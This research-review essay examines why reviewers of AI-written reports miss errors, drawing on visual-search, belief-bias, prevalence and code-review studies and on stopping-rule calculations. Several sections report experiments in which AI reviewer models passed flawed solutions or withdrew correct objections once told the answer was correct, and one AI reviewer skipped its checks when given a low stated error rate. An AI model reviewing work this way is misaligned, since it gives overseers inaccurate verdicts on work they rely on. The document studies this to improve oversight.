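Adamo and colleagues proposed the attentional template theory in their 2021 review to unify these findings. An attentional template is a mental picture of what a person is looking for. Before a search, she can keep it in long-term memory, where it interferes with very little. When she finds a target, that real example becomes her new template. She holds it in working memory, which leaves less capacity for recognising anything else.

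This would explain why people seem to have less attention available after finding a first target, and why they are better at spotting a second target that looks like the first. The theory also explains the evidence on timing, because the new template fades from working memory after a while, so someone who keeps searching gets past the period when she is most likely to miss things.

The theory has little direct support so far, and Adamo and colleagues call it largely untested. The virtual mammograms gave mixed results. The theory predicts that experienced readers should be better at finding second lesions that match the first, but they were not. They did find matching lesions faster, taking 3.9 seconds after the first lesion, compared with 5.7 seconds for lesions of a different type. The undergraduates took 5.8 and 10.8 seconds.

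The theory also makes the forest experiment harder to interpret. Early stopping and a fading template both predict that people who search for longer after a find will miss less, so the correlations Hollingworth and colleagues report can't distinguish between them. The shorter searches are direct evidence that people stopped earlier, but they don't show how many misses this caused. Tracking people's eyes on the same scenes would help, because people should mostly miss faces they never looked at if early stopping is the cause, but should look at many of the faces they miss if the cause is a template.

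Another test would compare how well people find second targets that do and do not resemble the first as the search goes on. The template theory predicts that people will be better at finding the similar ones at first, and that the difference will shrink with time.

### From images to text

Early stopping could well be a bigger problem in text than in a chest X-ray. A radiologist can take in much of an X-ray at a glance, so her eyes may land on an abnormality even if she is in a hurry. The reviewer of the heart-monitor report has to look up each claim separately, and if she stops at claim 9, she leaves 31 unchecked. In this respect the report is more like a CT scan, where readers did spend less time on the other slices.

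In the forest scenes, though, an obvious face made a faint one less likely, whereas an error in an AI report probably makes others more likely. People in the laboratory may come to expect one target per display. A reviewer who similarly expects one error per report would stop looking after finding the first, even though that error gives her reason to keep looking.

Errors in text can also cause one another, unlike a fracture and a nodule. If a report uses a wrong figure in a later calculation, a reviewer who catches the figure probably knows where to look next. Finding the first error could then help her find the second, a possibility none of these experiments allowed for.

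The attentional blink is unlikely to matter much. It lasts half a second, and a reviewer who finds a wrong number will usually spend longer than that writing a note about it. She might still be preoccupied with the error for several minutes, especially if it casts doubt on the conclusion, but experiments with Ts and coloured squares provide little evidence about that kind of distraction.

A bias towards similar errors seems more plausible. After she catches a wrong number in claim 9, she may start comparing numbers and miss the mistake in claim 24's recommendation, which is in a category. The experienced mammogram readers showed no such bias in what they found, so a reviewer who knows the different kinds of mistakes AI systems make might avoid it too.

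This bias requires the reviewer to have found a first error. A reviewer who has only confirmed that the report's conclusion is right has no error in mind to bias her towards similar ones, but she may still stop early.

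## How a correct conclusion lowers scrutiny of the steps behind it

People who already believe a conclusion are more likely to accept a bad argument for it. Psychologists call this belief bias and have studied it for decades with short logic puzzles. A reviewer who has just confirmed the conclusion of an AI report is in a similar position, because she also has reason to believe the conclusion before she judges the steps behind it.

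### Bad arguments for believable conclusions

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), 24 students read short passages and decided whether a conclusion followed from them. Only two sentences in each passage, the premises, were relevant. In one passage, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes.

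It is true that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the premises, which would still hold if every addictive thing were a cigarette. Students accepted 92% of invalid arguments like this one, but only 8% when the same form of argument led to an unbelievable conclusion, such as "some cigarettes are not addictive."

Evans and colleagues ran two more experiments with similar results. The table shows how often students said that the conclusion followed.

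| Argument | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the second experiment, some students saw the premises without the surrounding passage and showed the same pattern. In the third, the instructions stressed twice that students should answer yes only if the conclusion followed logically. They still accepted two-thirds of the bad arguments for believable conclusions.

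Half of the believable conclusions the students saw came from invalid arguments, so believability did not indicate whether the reasoning was valid. In an AI report, however, a correct conclusion is some evidence that the steps are right, so a reviewer who checks them less carefully after confirming the conclusion is making a smaller mistake than the students did.

### Skipping the premises or excusing them

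Evans and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is a form of early stopping, in which people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only if they disagree. The second is that people misunderstand what "follows" means and accept any believable conclusion that the premises don't rule out. The third is that the believable conclusions were more extreme than the unbelievable ones. Other students had rated the believable conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

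Evans and colleagues asked 48 of the students to think aloud to see what they were checking. When the conclusion was believable, students mentioned it but neither premise in 43% of the recordings, compared with 38% when it was unbelievable. The researchers judged this difference too small to explain the results. Even when students reasoned from the premises to the conclusion, they accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

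Reading times also give little evidence that people stop checking early. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 48 students 16 puzzles on a computer that hid each premise until they clicked on it. On average, the time students spent on the premises did not differ significantly between believable and unbelievable conclusions (p = 0.54), although the experiment could have missed a small difference. They should have spent less time on the premises of puzzles with believable conclusions if those conclusions made them stop checking. Two earlier studies had found that people spent more time on such puzzles.

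Students spent longest on the premises when logic and belief conflicted. Among the puzzles with believable conclusions, they looked longer at the premises of invalid arguments than at those of valid ones (p = 0.001). They seem to have noticed that something was wrong, yet they still showed the usual belief bias. They resemble the reviewer who sees that the heart-rate threshold in claim 9 differs from the guideline but decides not to flag it.

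People may therefore need less evidence to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion, but distinguish good arguments from bad ones just as well. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) found this pattern in two experiments, reported in *Belief bias is response bias*. A reviewer who believes an output's conclusion would then need more evidence before reporting an error.

The percentages in the table can't show whether the believability of a conclusion changed how well the 64 students reasoned or only their threshold for accepting an argument. The formula for d′ gives about 0.7 with believable conclusions and 1.4 with unbelievable ones, which suggests a difference in reasoning, but it assumes that valid arguments vary as much in how convincing they seem as invalid ones do. If valid arguments vary about twice as much, a single level of skill with two different thresholds reproduces all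 four percentages.

A better test is to show people two arguments and ask which one is valid. They have to choose one, so it doesn't matter how much evidence they normally demand before accepting an argument. The first two experiments in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) used this test and found no belief bias. Researchers still disagree about whether beliefs also affect the reasoning itself, at least in some people.

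If the same thing happens with AI reports, some reviewers will notice errors but excuse them because the conclusion is right. Asking reviewers about the answer and the steps separately might help.

### Stopping at a welcome result

Logic puzzles are a poor test of early stopping because they have only two premises to check. People have more opportunity to stop early when they can choose how much evidence to look at.

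In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez let people choose when to stop looking at the evidence. Decision Science News quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of one of their experiments, in which people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. When they liked the student, they kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something good, but when they disliked him, they stopped after a few.

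In another experiment, people tested themselves for a medical condition with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Those who thought a change would mean they were healthy waited longer than those who thought it would mean they were ill. So people looked at more evidence when it seemed to lead to a conclusion they didn't want.

A reviewer with other reports waiting will often welcome a correct conclusion, because a wrong one would mean more work. The card experiment is weaker evidence than the paper strips, because people who dislike a student may also expect him to be less intelligent. They might then need fewer cards to feel sure, even if they had no preference about the result.

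### AI reviewers with the answer in hand

None of these experiments had people check the steps of a solution after learning that its answer was right. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment like this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, but the reviewers were AI models.

The researchers took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to be hard for AI systems. Three models each answered every question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. The researchers did not plant any errors. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the solutions, and two AI models did so in all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing the source of each label.

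| Final answer | No error in the steps | At least one error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 130 | 24 | 154 |
| Wrong | 0 | 83 | 83 |

Eight other models or versions then reviewed the solutions twice, once without the right answer and once with it and an assurance that it was correct. The instructions warned that a solution could reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

When the reviewers had the answer, their average hit rate rose from 62% to 84% and their false-alarm rate fell from 34% to 24%, so they seemed much better at checking physics.

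But almost all of the improvement in the hit rate came from solutions with wrong answers, where the rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. A reviewer can catch these by comparing the two answers, without reading any of the steps. Qwen3-32B, one of the weakest reviewers, caught 96% of them, and Fable 5, the strongest, caught 99%.

For the 24 solutions with a right answer and an error in the steps, the average hit rate fell from about 52% to 44% when reviewers knew the answer. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the drop could be due to chance, but knowing the answer is unlikely to have helped much. Six of the eight reviewers caught fewer of these errors, one caught the same number and one caught slightly more.

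The reviewers also raised fewer false alarms about solutions with right answers. Yeadon and colleagues combined the two changes into balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of error-free solutions passed. Guessing would score 0.5. Among solutions with right answers, the average score barely changed, from 0.586 to 0.597. Knowing that the answer was right mostly made the models more likely to pass the solution, as a believable conclusion seems to do with people.

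A simple program that compared only the answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.888, while the reviewers averaged 0.796 when they had the answer. The program would have raised no false alarms and caught 83 of the 107 solutions with errors. It would have missed the other 24, which reached the right answer despite an error.

The models behaved similarly when they received the answer only after giving a verdict. Of the solutions they had passed, they then flagged 94% of those with wrong answers but only 18% of the flawed ones with right answers.

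Learning the answer also led the models to withdraw some correct objections. When the answer was right but the steps contained an error, models that saw the answer were 18.9 points more likely to withdraw a flag than models simply asked to reconsider. When the solution had no errors, they were 41.4 points more likely to withdraw a flag, which was the correct thing to do.

### Giving the reviewers a wrong answer

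The errors behind right answers may just have been harder to spot. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they told reviewers was correct.

One experiment used seven of the models and 82 solutions with wrong answers. When the reviewers were given a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, they flagged the solution 65.9 points less often than when they had the real answer and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer.

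The reviewers passed some errors that they had already found. In 177 cases, a model without the answer had correctly identified the first false step. The same model passed only two of those solutions when it had the real answer, but 98 (55%) when it had the false one.

Even models that were good at finding errors flagged far fewer of these solutions when given the false answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% without an answer and 19% with the false one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

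The researchers also tried the reverse, giving reviewers a wrong answer to compare with 50 error-free solutions. This raised the share they flagged by 58.0 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model marked an interior step as wrong, even though the researchers had found no errors in those steps.

A reviewer can reasonably defer to an answer that someone has certified as correct. If the answer is right, an apparently fatal mistake in the steps may be the reviewer's own misunderstanding. This could also explain why a false assurance reduced detection by 38.9 points but a true one by only about 8. Most of the errors behind right answers did not cast doubt on the answer, so learning that it was right gave reviewers less reason to doubt what they had found.

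Reviewers can also accept a wrong answer because the reference answer is wrong. The researchers closely examined 99 of the benchmark's questions and judged the official answer to be wrong or physically defective in 16. Someone who checks an AI report's conclusion against an outdated guideline could likewise accept a wrong conclusion, and then be too lenient with the steps that led to it.

We can't infer from these results how large the effect would be in people. The models received each solution in full and had no other work waiting. People could do worse because they can close the document before reaching an error and may have other work to get to. But they might also be more sceptical than a model when someone tells them that an answer is correct.

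### What a correct answer is worth as evidence

A reviewer should worry less about errors once she knows that the answer is right. In the same counts, 107 of all 237 solutions (45%) contained an error, compared with 24 of the 154 with right answers (16%). The chance of an error was therefore about two-thirds lower among solutions with right answers than among all solutions.

All 130 error-free solutions had a right answer, but only 24 of the 107 flawed ones (22%) did. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds of an error by 0.22, from 107:130 to 24:130.

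That justifies checking less carefully, but one in six solutions with a right answer still contained an error. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 24 solutions. If the solutions are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 22%. The estimate may also be too low, because the people and models labelling the errors knew the right answers, which may have made them too lenient.

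How much the remaining errors matter depends on what the reader will do with the solution. Eight of the 24 were in exploratory work or were corrected later. Seven were in side claims, and seven were calculation mistakes that did not change the answer. Only two undermined the argument for the answer.

One of those two solutions had to count how many values in a set were below 14. It treated two of the values as identical, when they were about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was right. If the question had asked about values below 11.8, the same assumption would have given the wrong count. The mistake would not have harmed someone who only needed the answer, but it might have harmed someone who reused the method.

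Other research also suggests that right answers often come with wrong steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to map how the steps depended on one another in 1,260 pieces of AI reasoning. In models trained to reason at length, most of the wrong steps played no part in the final answer. The models often corrected their own mistakes a few steps later.

Mistakes that a model makes and then abandons while working through a problem do little harm, but a reader may rely on any claim in a finished report, including claims unrelated to the conclusion.

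A correct conclusion is therefore weaker evidence that the rest is correct in a report than in a physics solution. The hospital's report on heart monitors could get the date of a regulator's investigation wrong by years without changing its recommendation. Suppose the conclusion depends on eight of the other 39 claims, and an error in any of those eight would make it wrong. At the cardiology team's error rate of 3.2% per claim, 73% of such reports would contain at least one error. Confirming the conclusion rules out errors in it and in those eight claims, but the other 31 could still be wrong, so the chance of an error only falls to 64% (1 − 0.968³¹).

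The reviewer could then reasonably spend less time on the eight claims, but she would have little reason to spend less on the other 31. She might have slightly more confidence in those 31 if some AI systems are generally more reliable than others, because a correct conclusion makes it more likely that she is dealing with a reliable one.

### How to test this with people

Researchers could test the effect directly by giving people AI reports with correct conclusions and a few planted errors, then measuring what share of those errors they find. Everyone would read the same reports. Half of the reviewers would first check the conclusion against its source, while the others would first check an unrelated claim that takes just as long. Both groups would then check the rest.

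The comparison group would need to start with a different claim because checking the conclusion takes time and effort. If that group did nothing first, reviewers who had checked the conclusion could have a lower hit rate simply because they were more tired. All reviewers would also need to know that the reports could contain errors even if the conclusion was right.

The software should record which sources each person opens and for how long, to distinguish people who stop early from people who become more lenient.

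Some of the planted errors should be in claims that support the conclusion, and others in claims unrelated to it. Confirming the conclusion gives reviewers some reason to check the supporting claims less carefully, but very little reason to do so for the unrelated ones. A similar drop in scrutiny of both would suggest that reviewers were trusting the whole report because one part of it was right.

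To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group in the experiment would need about 385 opportunities to catch a planted error. That is about 130 reviews per group if each report has three errors. The number would be higher if each person reviewed several reports, because some people are better at spotting errors than others.

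## How long to keep checking when most outputs are right

To judge whether a reviewer stopped too early, we need to know when they should have stopped. Checking everything can take longer than dealing with the occasional error that slips through, so it isn't always worthwhile. In the 1940s, the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy how long to search for something that may not be there. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies Koopman's theory to checking AI drafts.

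### When another minute stops paying

Suppose a draft contains one error, which takes a reviewer k minutes to find on average. If her chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long she has already looked, the chance that she finds it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/k). With k = 5, that chance is 63% for five minutes of looking and 86% for ten.

But most drafts may have no error. Let q be the share that do. An error she finds takes R minutes to repair, and one she misses costs somebody c minutes later on. After V minutes, another minute of checking has a chance of about (q/k) · exp(−V/k) of turning up an error, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking is worth the time as long as

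(q/k) · exp(−V/k) · (c − R) > 1.

The best time to stop is when the two sides are equal, which gives

V = k ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = k/(c − R).

If q is below q₀, she shouldn't check at all.

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error leads to ten hours of lost time. That makes q₀ about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for about nine minutes. If only 1% do, she should spend less than a minute on each. So a reviewer who stops after a minute may be careless with one AI system and about right with another.

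The table adds a second reviewer, who thinks the AI makes errors a tenth as often as it does. The escape rate is the share of drafts that still contain an error when the reviewer passes them on.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Escape rate | Checking time with too much trust | Escape rate with too much trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | none | 1% |
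| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | none | 5% |
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 4.3 min | 8.5% |

The third column shows that when the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, a reviewer who knows the rate passes on just as many errors, though she saves seven minutes per draft. She stops when the expected gain from another minute of checking has fallen to one minute, and she reaches that point sooner with a better AI. The escape rate falls only once the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. Until then, making errors easier to find would improve quality more than improving the AI would. If the average time to find an error fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the escape rate would halve.

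It is safer to underrate an AI than to overrate it. At a 5% error rate, the trusting reviewer spends nine fewer minutes checking than someone who knows the true rate, but she misses more errors. If those errors are counted as lost time, she ends up about 16 minutes worse off per draft. A reviewer who is ten times too suspicious loses only seven minutes.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer cares about the later loss as much as if it were her own, but it often falls on somebody else. If she gives it only a tenth of its true weight, c falls to 60 minutes and q₀ rises to 10%. She would then have no reason to check drafts with a 5% error rate, even if she knew that rate exactly.

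The flat escape rate depends on the assumption that the reviewer is equally likely to find the error in any minute. The rate drifted when Lijo tried curves on which errors became easier or harder to find as checking went on. But too much trust didn't slow the work or reduce the number of escapes in any of the 12 comparisons.

### AI reviewers with a false error rate

Lijo tested part of this question on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft gave nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings and had either no error or one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

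In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft and missed nine of the 12, so 22.5% of all drafts kept a wrong figure. Under the time values given in the prompt, the skipped lookups saved 21 minutes per draft, while the missed errors lost 135 minutes per draft.

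All the misses were search errors, since the reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. The low stated error rate therefore led the reviewer to look less. Yeadon and colleagues' physics reviewers, by contrast, excused what they had seen because of a supposedly correct answer.

A warning did little good. A third version of the prompt repeated the 3% figure but added an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer missed wrong figures in seven briefs.

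In the experiment that varied the true error rate and stated it honestly, 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine, although the formula recommends adjusting effort gradually. At a 2% error rate, three-quarters of the reviews used no lookups, and from 10% upwards they all used nine. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models workers who decide what to hand to an AI and how hard to check it, also predicts abrupt switches like this. In this experiment, a brief check would have been slightly better at low error rates, because even a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

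The test can't confirm that escape rates stay flat as an AI improves. Nine lookups always exposed the error, so nothing escaped when the reviewer checked everything, whereas the formula leaves some chance of a miss however long the search lasts. The test also used only one model and one kind of task, and its prompt stated the costs. Human reviewers seldom know the error rate or the cost of a miss.

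### What a first error implies about the rest

A more serious limit for the reviewer of the heart-monitor report is that the formula assumes a draft has at most one error that matters. If that were true, she would be right to stop after finding an error at claim 9, because there would be nothing left to look for.

With several possible errors, the first one is evidence about the others. Suppose that half of an AI's reports have 1% of their claims wrong and the other half have 10% wrong. Before the reviewer checks anything, she should expect 5.5% of the claims in a report to be wrong. She then picks one claim at random and finds that it is wrong. This is ten times as likely in a bad report as in a good one, so the chance that she has a bad report rises from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%. The expected error rate for the remaining claims is

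(10/11) × 10% + (1/11) × 1% ≈ 9.2%.

This can change what she should do. Suppose a claim takes three minutes to check, and a wrong one takes 10 minutes to repair now or 50 later. Another check saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 3/40, or 7.5%. She could reasonably stop at 5.5%, but should carry on at 9.2%.

Each correct claim lowers the expected error rate, but by much less than a wrong claim raises it. It takes about 24 correct claims to offset one wrong one. When the reviewer closed the heart-monitor report after claim 21, she had seen 20 correct claims and one wrong one, claim 9. The twelve correct claims since then felt like a reason to stop, but they weren't enough to offset the error. On the same assumptions, the expected error rate for the remaining 19 claims was 6.4%, higher than before she started, and there was a 59% chance that at least one of them was wrong.

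These figures depend on how much reports differ from one another. If every report had 5.5% of its claims wrong, finding one error would reveal nothing about the rest. An error is also weaker evidence of others if the reviewer checked the most suspicious claim first, since even a good report may have one wrong claim.

Without a first error, a quiet stretch is harder to interpret than it seems. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, considers a search for a single target that is present with probability π. If the searcher has covered a share p of the possible places and never overlooks it, the chance that it is still there is

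(1 − p)π / (1 − pπ).

Suppose a 40-claim report has a 50% chance of containing exactly one error and is otherwise correct. After a reviewer finds the first 30 claims sound, the chance that an error remains falls to 20%. But that error would have to be among the last ten claims, so the chance that the next claim is wrong rises from 1.25% to 2%. If checking the first claim was worthwhile, checking the rest is too. In the mixture of good and bad reports, by contrast, finding the first twelve claims sound lowers the expected error rate from 5.5% to 3.2%, which makes stopping more reasonable.

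### How people respond to what they expect

Radiologists adjust their search to what they expect to find. Fanshawe reanalysed two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists and 30 chest X-rays. Half of the X-rays had abnormalities, but the researchers told the radiologists that the share was 30%, 50% or 73%. Radiologists who expected 30% spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal X-ray, while those who expected 73% spent 17 to 18 seconds.

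According to Fanshawe, these times are consistent with readers stopping once they thought the chance of an undetected abnormality in the image was slightly below 20%. Readers who expected 30% would reach that point after searching about half of the image. The times in one study fit a single threshold of about 16% at all three levels. In the other, the two lower levels fit 19%, but the same formula implies that readers who expected 73% continued until the chance was about 9%. The calculation also assumes that readers searched at a constant speed and never overlooked anything.

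Looking longer did not necessarily help. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, reports that radiologists' expectations about prevalence changed how they looked at chest X-rays but not how well they diagnosed them. This fits eye-tracking evidence that radiologists usually look at the abnormalities they miss on a chest X-ray.

After people find one target, whether they find a second depends partly on whether they expect one. In Stothart and Brockmole's experiment, people who expected a second target missed fewer, but they may also have been more careful in other ways. Hollingworth and Niu manipulated this expectation directly in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* by varying how often images contained two targets. When two-target images were rare, finding the first target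 made people more likely to miss the second.

Even when the average number of targets is the same, finding one may mean that the job is done if targets are spread evenly, but it suggests that there are more if they come in clusters. The searchers in *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search* adapted only partly to such differences. A reviewer of AI reports would find it harder to learn whether errors cluster, because nobody tells her which ones she missed.

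### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%. Other researchers have since found the effect with baggage X-rays, road hazards and pictures of skin lesions.

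The rarity of targets also affects experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

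| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in their normal work. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, so those seven were evidently visible. But the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, a false alarm did not send a healthy woman for more tests, so readers were freer to report anything doubtful.

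*How one block of trials influences the next* describes the prevalence effect as mostly, but not entirely, a shift to a stricter reporting threshold. The mammogram figures give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in normal work, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in normal work. These estimates of d′ are rough, though, because the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

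People also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people then look at fewer objects and are quicker to answer that nothing is there. But early stopping can't fully explain why people miss rare targets more often, because they do so even when there is nothing to search. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students judged pictures of single white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

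Adding more reviewers may not help in such cases. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each cell. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the majority missed even more of them than the average student did. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a cell, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong.

Reviewers' attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches where either 10% or 50% of displays had a target. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If that is right, telling a reviewer to read to the end won't be enough, because she could read every claim while thinking about something else.

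Not every study has found the usual pattern in experts. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) asked ten radiologists and a group of novices to look for three kinds of lesion, with prevalences from 2% to 40%. The radiologists missed the most common kind more often than the others, while the novices missed all three about equally. Experts may bring expectations from their normal work that a few laboratory sessions don't change.

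How rare errors are for a reviewer of AI reports depends on whether she counts claims or reports. At the cardiology team's rate, about one claim in 31 would be wrong, but nearly three-quarters of 40-claim reports would contain an error. A reviewer who thinks of her task as judging claims may come to accept each new claim almost automatically, while one who thinks of it as finding what is wrong with each report should expect to find an error in most of them. Experiments on the prevalence effect usually have one decision per image, so they don't show which rate would affect a reviewer's behaviour.

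### Complacency with reliable systems

Researchers who study pilots and other operators of automated systems call checking too little "complacency". *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes it as monitoring a system less than some normative standard requires, with worse performance as a result. By this definition, someone who checks a better system less often isn't complacent if checking has become less worthwhile. Lijo's formula is one way to calculate how much less checking is justified.

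In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they concluded that complacency and the uncritical acceptance of automated advice both come from how people divide their attention, and that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about. Complacency is also more common with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

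A better AI could lead to worse work. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI recommendations of varying quality. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and made worse judgements than those with the poorer one. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) adds that more experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI but, with the better AI, did worse than inexperienced ones. In Lijo's basic formula, a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate never passes on more errors because the AI has improved. The recruiters may have overestimated the better AI, or cared too little about the outcome to check its recommendations.

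Reviewers who judge an AI by counting the errors they catch could come to overestimate it, even if their attitude to it doesn't change. Suppose 3% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer initially knows this. She checks each draft for about six minutes, the time given by Lijo's formula, and finds errors in only 2.2% of drafts. If she takes 2.2% as the AI's error rate, she will check less and find even fewer errors. After seven revisions of her estimate, she stops checking altogether, and the escape rate has risen from 0.85% to 3%. If the error rate were 5%, her checking time would fall but then level off, with an escape rate of about 1.1%. Planting occasional errors would help her estimate how many she misses.

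Users of language models describe something similar. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which is consistent with the stopping formula.

The same researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. When the defect made a test fail, participants readily noticed that something was wrong. When the tests passed despite the defect, participants often missed it and were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. More time on the generic checks would not have helped, though the people who ran them may have felt they had looked long enough.

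The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. In the stopping formula, a longer repair time (R) also makes checking less worthwhile, but the effect should be small when a missed error wastes ten hours. Raising R from 10 to 30 minutes shortens the best checking time at a 5% error rate by only about ten seconds. A reviewer who must make the repair herself, and will never hear about the errors she missed, has a much stronger reason to let a doubtful claim pass.

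## Missed errors in code review, proofreading and manuscript review

Programmers who review code and scientists who review papers do much the same job as someone checking an AI report. They read a long text that is mostly right, without being told how many errors it contains. Researchers have planted errors in both kinds of text and counted how many the reviewers caught. Some of these experiments also raise the possibility that reviewers catch fewer errors towards the end, for reasons largely unrelated to having found an error or confirmed a conclusion.

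### Bugs in the first file and the last

Programmers usually propose changes to shared software through a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reviews before anyone adds them to the project. GitHub and similar sites list the edited files in alphabetical order. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether reviewers pay less attention to files further down the list.

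Researchers collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, 26,685 of which had at least one comment from a human reviewer. Files lower in a pull request's file list received fewer comments. After adjusting for how many lines had changed, how many people had commented and whether the file was a test, the researchers estimated that the odds of a file receiving any comment were still roughly 29% lower at the end of the list than at the start.

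Fewer comments on later files don't necessarily mean less attention, because those files may have had fewer problems. A reviewer may also comment on the first instance of a problem and ask the programmer to fix the rest. One of the researchers read 100 pull requests and found that reviewers did this in only eight.

Fregnan and colleagues measured missed errors directly in an experiment with 106 people, about two-thirds of them software developers. Each person reviewed five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. The researchers randomly chose which bug came first and did not tell participants that the files contained bugs.

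One bug denied customers at membership level 2 a 10% discount that, according to the documentation, applied to levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program charge British customers twice the correct shipping cost.

| Bug | Found in the first file | Found in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

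Fregnan and colleagues describe the first row as 64% lower odds of finding the discount bug when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who missed it, so they fell from 34/22, or 1.55, to 18/32, or 0.56. A 64% cut in the odds lowers the chance of finding a bug by less than 64%, and the size of the drop depends on the starting chance. A reviewer with a 50% chance has odds of 1, which the cut reduces to 0.36, for a chance of 0.36/1.36, or about 26%. For a reviewer who starts with a 90% chance, the same cut reduces it to 76%.

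Later papers have misreported this figure. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports it as a 64% higher chance of catching a bug when its file comes first. The discount bug was actually 69% more likely to be found in the first file, and the two bugs together were 43% more likely.

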